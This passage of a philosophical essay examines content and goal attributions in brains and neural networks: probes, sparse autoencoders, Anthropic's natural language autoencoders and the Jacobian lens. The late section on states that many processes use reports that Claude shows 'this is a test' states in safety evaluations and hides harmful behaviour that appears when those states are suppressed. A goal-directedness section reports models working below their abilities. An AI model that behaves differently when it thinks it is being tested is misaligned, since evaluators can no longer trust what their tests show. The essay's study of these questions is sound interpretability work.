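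Egan treats the frog in the same way. In the comments on her summary, she says a scientist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environment, "food" to explain how the process helps it survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. If she is right, Millikan and Neander are answering different questions, not disagreeing about a fact.

A reader objected that Egan had presupposed an interpretation, because calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. She replied that scientists do use content to describe what they want to explain, but that it doesn't follow that they use it in the explanation. This seems right. A doctor can start from a patient's complaint that he is seeing double and end with an explanation that mentions only muscles and nerves.

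The gloss needs an interpreter, but that interpreter is a scientist, not a homunculus. This is a problem only because Egan extends her account beyond neurons to everyday talk of beliefs, and says that mental states have meaning only relative to a gloss that somebody has a practical reason to give. The scientist's own thoughts then have meaning only relative to a gloss, and so do the thoughts of whoever provides that gloss. Dennett avoided a similar regress by saying that an interpretation need only be *possible*. Egan would find this harder to say, because her glosses depend on people's purposes, and having a purpose already involves being in a state with content.

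Other critics doubt that Egan can separate the theory from the gloss. Shagrir argues that if a gate's physical workings don't settle whether it computes AND or OR, the mathematical content may also be only a gloss. Egan seems willing to accept this, since she says there is little point in asking whether a neural structure *really* represents a particular vector. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of her view "uneasy bedfellows". One possible problem is that scientists often use content to identify the vehicle, as when they group scattered cells because they all respond to faces. If the content is only a convenience, the grouping may be too.

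*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues the opposite, that content does explain things in some neuroscientific studies. The example of the walker and the shadow suggests how. She lifts her foot, warns her friend about a step and steers her pushchair around it. Each action could have its own causal explanation, but "she thought there was a step" explains why they occurred together. This is a reason to think that content can explain what a whole person does, but it gives less support to the claim that each change of sign in her visual system has its own content.

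### Representation as a useful fiction

If content is only a convenient way of talking, claims about it may be false but useful. Sprevak examined this idea in "Fictionalism about Neural Representations" (2013). A fictionalist treats "this cell represents an edge" much as a physics teacher treats a frictionless slope, as a useful pretence. The fictionalist therefore doesn't have to find content in nature, as Dretske and Millikan try to do, or ask neuroscientists to give up a useful vocabulary, as Ramsey often does.

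*Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) presents Egan's view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. On Egan's view, scientists who say that a cell represents an edge are giving an informal description that is appropriate for their purposes, not pretending. Relative to that description, the cell's response can be accurate or mistaken.

Hutto and Myin argue in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that such views concede too much, because if content is only a convenient label, scientists lose their main reason for positing representations. Egan can reply that her vehicles still do all the causing. But then "representation" just means whatever does the causing, and Ramsey will ask why we should call it a representation rather than a cause.

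Sprevak himself doubted that fictionalism would succeed. He argued that it can't make sense of the role that representations play in scientific explanations, and that it doesn't avoid the problem of finding content in nature. For example, a neuroscientist who pretends that a cell represents an edge must have thoughts about the cell and about edges, and those thoughts can't get their content from her pretence.

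## Meanings attributed to parts of neural networks

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of a brain's cells at once. Researchers who study language models can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the same sentence again. They can therefore test much more precisely what a state does, but they still have to interpret a list of numbers to give it a label such as "French".

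A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and look for directions in that space that mean something.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The most direct method is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activity. It usually works like the linear decoders that neuroscientists use on groups of cells. Suppose a layer produces two numbers per sentence. Two French sentences give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two English ones give (1, 2) and (2, 4). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for both French sentences and −1 and −2 for the English ones, so it can classify a sentence as French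 when the result is positive. But a Spanish sentence at (5, 3) would also give 2, so the difference might stand for French, for Romance languages or for anything that isn't English.

The interpreter here is the researcher, who decided to look for languages and labelled the sentences. The probe only finds the arithmetic that best fits her labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can predict what is on a particular square from the model's activations, although nobody showed the model a board. This is a striking discovery about the information in the network, but people who knew the game had the idea of looking for squares.

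Probes can also succeed by accident. If each activation has 1,000 numbers and there are only 500 sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit even labels assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore test probes on new sentences. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and any given property.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a property first. It is a second network, which learns to copy the first network's activations by way of a much larger layer where only a few units can be active at once. It rebuilds an activation $h$ as

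$$h\approx b+a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots$$

where $b$ is constant, each $d$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and nearly all the amounts $a$ are zero. With a typical setting of 64 units for every number in the activation, an activation of 512 numbers gets 32,768 possible directions, of which perhaps 32 are in use at a time.

These directions come without labels. Researchers collect the passages that activate a direction most strongly and ask another language model what they have in common. If it answers "references to royalty", they test that label by showing a model more passages with certain words marked and asking which marked words fit the description. The interpreter is now the language model that writes the label. It is given the passages that activate the direction, but not what the network does with that activation.

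Researchers still influence which units there are to label, because they choose the autoencoder's size, and a larger one may split one unit into several more specific ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They think the best division depends on what researchers want to explain or control. They also object to using "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for the thing it supposedly stands for, which confuses vehicle with content. For example, the word could refer either to a direction that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or to the bridge itself.

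### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If automatic labels describe what a network has learned, they should fit badly when it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the open Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced the weights with random ones and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Another language model, Llama 3.1, then labelled 100 units from each autoencoder and scored the labels. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

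As a control, the researchers took a trained model but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they scramble a word such as "king" in much the same way each time, so a unit can respond to it reliably. The label "the word 'king'" would then be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about kings. Heap and colleagues did find that units from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while units in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

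Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks, not that they find nothing. Earlier researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained single-layer networks from random ones by the scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) got much better results from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models.

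These replies defend the autoencoders, but they don't justify inferring from a good label that the network represents what the label describes. A random network carries plenty of information about its input but makes no sensible use of it, as its very poor predictions of the next word show.

### Criteria for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard in "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023). She requires three things before we say that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input:

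1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity can represent the property wrongly.

Researchers can test each condition. They can train a probe, then remove the information it finds and see whether the network performs worse. To test for misrepresentation, they can change the activity for "the cat" so that it indicates a plural subject, and see whether the network continues with "sit" instead of "sits".

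Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, claims that four conditions are together enough for a state of a system to be a representation, but does not claim that all four are necessary. The state carries information about something (information), and the system can exploit that information (exploitability). Exploiting it enables behaviour that is related to that thing and survives small changes in circumstances (behaviour). The state also plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour (role).

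Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, for example, can't exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner does nothing that concerns the ink.

Misrepresentation isn't one of the four conditions. Unlike Shea, Yetman also doesn't tie representation to success, because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round still has a map, even though they reliably get lost. That is true of maps, but their makers had already settled what they were about. Nobody did this for an activation, and without success as a standard it is hard to say which facts would make it wrong. This difficulty doesn't refute Yetman, who argues only that language models have representations and leaves open whether these are about the world or only about text.

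### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recently read a model's internal state and altered it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated activations into English with two modified copies of the model they were studying. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, uses the description alone to estimate the activation. Both are trained to make this estimate as close as possible to the original. The trained pairs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among activations, compared with none if the estimate were always the average activation.

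The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". They translated the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, into a description that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the difference between the two activations gave a direction from rabbit to mouse.

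They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, in only one layer. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Changing the activation at the line break changed the rhyme in a way that fitted the edited description, which is good evidence for exploitability and role. The evidence for robust behaviour is weaker because the method often failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more in another layer, or that the model may spread it over several tokens.

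Even the information condition is less certain than it looks, because the verbaliser is a copy of a model that can find rhymes itself. If the activation carried only "carrot" and "grab it", the verbaliser could have supplied the rabbit. The edit does not fully remove this doubt, since a strong push towards mice might produce a mouse whether or not the model had been planning a rabbit. Removing the rabbit without replacing it would be more informative. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had done roughly that in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the activity they had labelled "rabbit", the model ended its line with "habit".

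Whether the state could misrepresent anything depends on what kind of content it has. A plan to write "rabbit" is like a command, which can be disobeyed but can't be false. Yetman's conditions explicitly cover only states that are supposed to fit the world, so they don't apply to plans. But the experiment is equally consistent with calling the state a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit", which would be false if the model wrote something else.

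### Matching any network to any algorithm

Altering a state is usually better evidence than reading it, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that altering it can also mislead. The paper examines a method for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm determines whether the names follow the pattern ABBA or ABAB, then uses the pattern to choose the answer. To test whether the network has a state for the pattern, researchers copy part of its activation for one sentence into its activation for another.

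| | Names in order | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Juana, Kristi … Kristi | ABBA | Juana |
| Donor sentence | Ann, Bob … Ann | ABAB | Bob |
| Original with the donor's pattern | Juana, Kristi … | ABAB | Kristi |

If the network answers "Kristi" after the transplant, it has given the answer the algorithm would give. The algorithm's score is the percentage of transplants in which the two answers match.

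The transplanted part needn't be a set of neurons. Researchers recode the activation into new coordinates, swap some of these and convert the result back. They normally allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if they allow any reversible recoding, a perfect match between network and algorithm always exists, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
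2. Different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers in the task.

Roughly, this works because each activation identifies the whole input. A complicated enough recoding can recover the input from the activation, work out whether the pattern is ABBA or ABAB, and put the answer in the coordinates that the researchers swap. After the swap, it can convert the result into an activation that leads to the required output. The recoding then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

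In experiments, they got this result even where the fifth assumption was false. Pythia models with random weights can't do the task with the names, yet a nonlinear recoding matched them to the algorithm in 100 per cent of transplants. In a small random network with a different task, a recoding did so in over 80 per cent. But the proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can find every match. When they tried to match that second task to an algorithm that first copies part of the input, all their recodings stayed at about 50 per cent.

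Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program relies on a similar freedom to group physical states however one likes. But his mapping covers only the states the rock actually goes through, while these recodings also predict what happens when researchers intervene, at least for transplants between possible inputs. Chalmers's machine that records all its inputs is a closer comparison, because the second assumption requires every layer to keep such a record. A recoding does not meet his requirement that each part of the computation have a separate region, because it mixes all the neurons in a layer.

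One reply is to allow only linear recodings. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. They also found that even a linear recoding sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the recoding may have learned part of the task.

A better reply is to test the recoding on unfamiliar cases. The nonlinear recoding did badly on names that hadn't appeared while the researchers were fitting it. If it had found a real state for the pattern ABBA, the names shouldn't have mattered.

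Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to match a network's activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs. This excludes an algorithm that only gets the same answers. It doesn't exclude Sutter's matches unless we also limit what counts as matching, because an unrestricted recoding can make the intermediate steps fit too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which suggests counting the recoding as part of the description, a limit like Dennett's test for real patterns. A recoding that contains the whole algorithm would then provide no compression. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better match, so borderline cases would remain.

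### What the translator supplied

A verbaliser that writes English has far more freedom than a linear probe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) remarks that older tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". With the new method, people no longer have to work out what a direction means because a language model does it for them.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable largely because the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and later penalised it for straying too far from ordinary language. In principle, the verbaliser and reconstructor could still develop a private code in which a false sentence reliably stood for a certain activation. Because the reconstructor consists mostly of the original model's early layers, a description that paraphrases the input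 might also produce a similar activation just because it resembles the input.

The verbaliser's descriptions contain falsehoods. If a text is about a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the text and found that they are usually right about the general theme and wrong about the details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They had no text against which to check claims that Claude suspected it was being tested, so they could only confirm that these became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

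Evidence that doesn't come from the verbaliser is more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then confirmed the problem without the verbaliser by finding faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

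A useful further test would use facts that the verbaliser could not predict from context. If a prompt mentions a randomly chosen locker number, and the verbaliser outputs it correctly from an activation several words later, the activation almost certainly carried the number. A correct output of "rabbit" is weaker evidence, because the word is much easier to predict after "carrot" and "grab it".

### States that many processes use

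Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid a separate translator by labelling states with tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

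where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the layer's activation at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. They average over many positions in a thousand prompts. This gives them, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to say it. If an activation points strongly in the direction for "France", the lens lists "France", even if the model never mentions the country on this occasion.

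The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so that effect is expected, but the claim that other processes also use these directions needs evidence. Gurnee and colleagues report that the directions interact with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do, as they should if many parts of the network write to them and read from them. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

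Researchers can narrow down a state's content by examining several ways the model uses it. They can swap the amounts of two directions in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose they swap "France" and "Japan" while the model is answering questions about France. If the state only prepared the model to say "Paris", the swap might disrupt its answer about the capital but not its other answers. If the state stands for the country, the capital should change to Tokyo, the currency to the yen and the continent to Asia. One label would then let researchers predict several different effects, unlike in Ramsey's firing pin example.

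These directions as a group connect broadly with the network, but this doesn't show that many processes use each one. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with the theory that the brain has a global workspace, a shared store of information that many specialised processes can use, but they don't claim that language models have the same architecture. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Gurnee and colleagues revised their report partly in response to questions the two had asked about earlier drafts.

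The lens sometimes lists "fake" or "fictional" when Claude is in a safety test, and suppressing these states can bring out harmful behaviour that the model would otherwise conceal. Suppose the same state occurred in a real conversation and made Claude behave as it does in tests. The state would be false, and so meet Harding's third condition, if it means "this is a test", but it could still be true if it means only "this looks like a test".

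## Goals attributed to neural networks and their parts

Saying that a model wants to pass a test attributes a goal to it as well as a belief. Such claims are hard to check because any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. A stone lying in a field maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else, and a program that always prints "left" maximises one that gives a point for every "left". If that were enough for having a goal, everything would have one. Such functions are also useless for Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, because we can write them down only after seeing the behaviour.

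### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device model predicts each action directly from what the system has just sensed and done. An agent model starts from a goal and predicts the actions that would achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device models give to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the average that the agent models give to it. For an observer who starts out undecided,

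$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

In one experiment, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent model has one balloon as its goal, while in the device models each move depends on the previous move and the square in front of the triangle. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path has a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent models and about 13 in a billion under the device models. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 99.9 per cent. When it runs in circles, the odds that it is a device are hundreds of millions to one.

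If longer descriptions get less weight, describing the stone with the trivial utility function has no advantage over describing it as a device, because a goal that merely lists the stone's behaviour is no shorter than a device model that lists it.

But the result depends on which models the observer allows. In one run the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns towards the green one. If the models let agents change their goals, the odds are hundreds of trillions to one that the triangle is an agent. If agents' goals must stay fixed, the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

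### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for agency by asking whether a system would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. They object that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock fails their test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

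Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse's chance of getting cheese is $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$ if it tries to go right and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, trying to go left gives the better chance, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch once it has had time to learn about the change.

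A further experiment can test whether the mouse's position is an end in itself or a means to cheese. If the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it is, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The program that prints "left" fails this test, and so does a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count a neural network's training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its policy no longer changes.

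That verdict is less convincing for language models. If a prompt tells a model that the "delete" command now saves files, the model may choose different commands and could then pass the test without retraining.

### How much does the goal help?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. For a single decision $d$ among $n$ options in situation $s$, their measure is

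$$\text{MEG}=\max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac1n\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a model that chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$, where $U$ is the utility function. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the model picks the best option. The average is over what the real system does.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2$, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always runs away from it, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour just as well.

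MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial goals by choosing in advance what the utility function may be about and leaving out the system's own actions. Otherwise any system that always does the same thing in the same situation could get the top score. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

The measure can still favour a goal that is too narrow. In one experiment, the target was enlarged from one square to as many as four. The best policy went to the nearest target squares, so it also looked strongly directed towards a utility function that rewarded only those.

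Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of problem is unavoidable. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness tell us how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system. For example, the mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or something yellow. An experimenter can rule out "something yellow" by offering the mouse yellow wax, but several candidates may fit the results of every test, as with the dogs that judged lines.

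They also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. The result shows that networks can do the same task with very different weights, but it is weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal and they didn't probe its activity.

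### Do language models try their best?

A system can fail because it lacks ability, even if it is pursuing its goal as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

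In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it can measure as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. To estimate its ability, the researchers separately ask it to measure a single block. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it did the single block. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because it achieves half of the possible 2 cm gain.

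The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all of which now have more capable successors. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still performed well below its abilities.

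This measure scores how fully the model pursues the goal given in the prompt, so a low score may reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish promptly or keep their answers short.

### Looking for goals inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner.

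The network processes the maze through many channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, where the cheese was somewhere else. This partly redirected the network towards the cheese's position in the other maze. But when that position was at the bottom right, the network usually went to the top right.

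Williams and colleagues argue that odd cases and breakdowns in behaviour are useful evidence about mechanisms. The trips to the empty corner are a good example, because they suggest that the channels only partly determine where the network goes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planning program or model of how the game works.

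Researchers trained linear probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which a box would later leave it. Each probe could also answer "never". Using the probes, the researchers could decode a plan before the network carried it out. The network does three rounds of calculation before each move, so they could also watch the plan develop. It seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

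When Bush and colleagues altered the plan inside the network, the network's moves changed. The plans also emerged at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time to calculate. Both results are evidence that the network uses the plans.

The evidence is weaker for a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square in a maze written as text. A nonlinear probe could identify what was on a square about 70 per cent of the time. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded by the probe. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

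However, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right for the real maze and only 82.5 per cent for the decoded one. If the model was following the decoded map, one would expect the reverse. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the player and the goal, but this also makes a move more likely to count as right. Interventions didn't settle the matter, as changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves.

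The model also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Getting the key may have been one of its goals, or the model may have learned from text about games that players usually pick keys up. Kenton and colleagues' test could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model still collects keys when the prompt says that doing so loses points.

### Having a goal and representing one

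When someone types an address into a car's navigation system, some of the system's memory cells represent the destination, but those cells don't have the goal of reaching it. The cheese channels may not even represent a destination. A network that avoided cheese would also need to track the cheese's location, so the channels could mean "the cheese is here" rather than "go here".

Researchers could test this with a network that has learned to fetch the cheese when a light is green and go to a bell when it is red. If the channels track the cheese's location under both lights, they are more like a map. If they track the bell's location instead when the light is red, they represent the current goal.

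The maze network's tendency to go to the top right may not depend on any state that represents the corner. The tendency could instead be spread across the weights, as the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early was spread across its code. The whole network could then have a goal that none of its parts represents, although many parts help give it that goal.

The Sokoban network seems to represent something it is going to do. But a plan to push a box left is only a means to the goal of getting every box onto a target. The network may have no separate state for that goal, and its plans may just tend to end there. None of this requires a part of the network to want anything, so Bennett and Hacker's objection doesn't apply.

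### Beliefs and desires

In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers look inside AI systems for propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that the door is locked or wanting it to be locked. He uses these terms broadly and does not assume that the system is conscious. One long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes.

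For such a log, researchers would have to find the concepts "dog", "man" and "bite", but they would also have to find out who bites whom and whether the system believes this, wants it or is only considering it.

Researchers could distinguish beliefs from desires by altering each separately. Suppose a system wants cheese and believes that cheese is on the left and water is on the right.

| What the researchers change | Where the system goes | Where it says the cheese is |
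|---|---|---|
| Nothing | left | left |
| Its belief, so that the cheese and water trade places | right | right |
| Its desire, from cheese to water | right | left |

Both changes send the system to the right, so its movements alone can't show which state the researchers altered. Arghal and colleagues describe their work as propositional interpretability, but their map probes test for something like a belief about where the goal square is. To find a desire to reach the goal square, they could tell the model to avoid it and see which states change while the map stays the same.

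A log would also have to record why Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once. The model may have wanted to finish quickly, or believed that one measurement was enough. It remarked that it should probably measure again, which counts against the second explanation unless it was only imitating what a careful person would write. If researchers found a state they took to be a desire to finish quickly, suppressing that state should also make the model work longer on tasks that involve no measuring.
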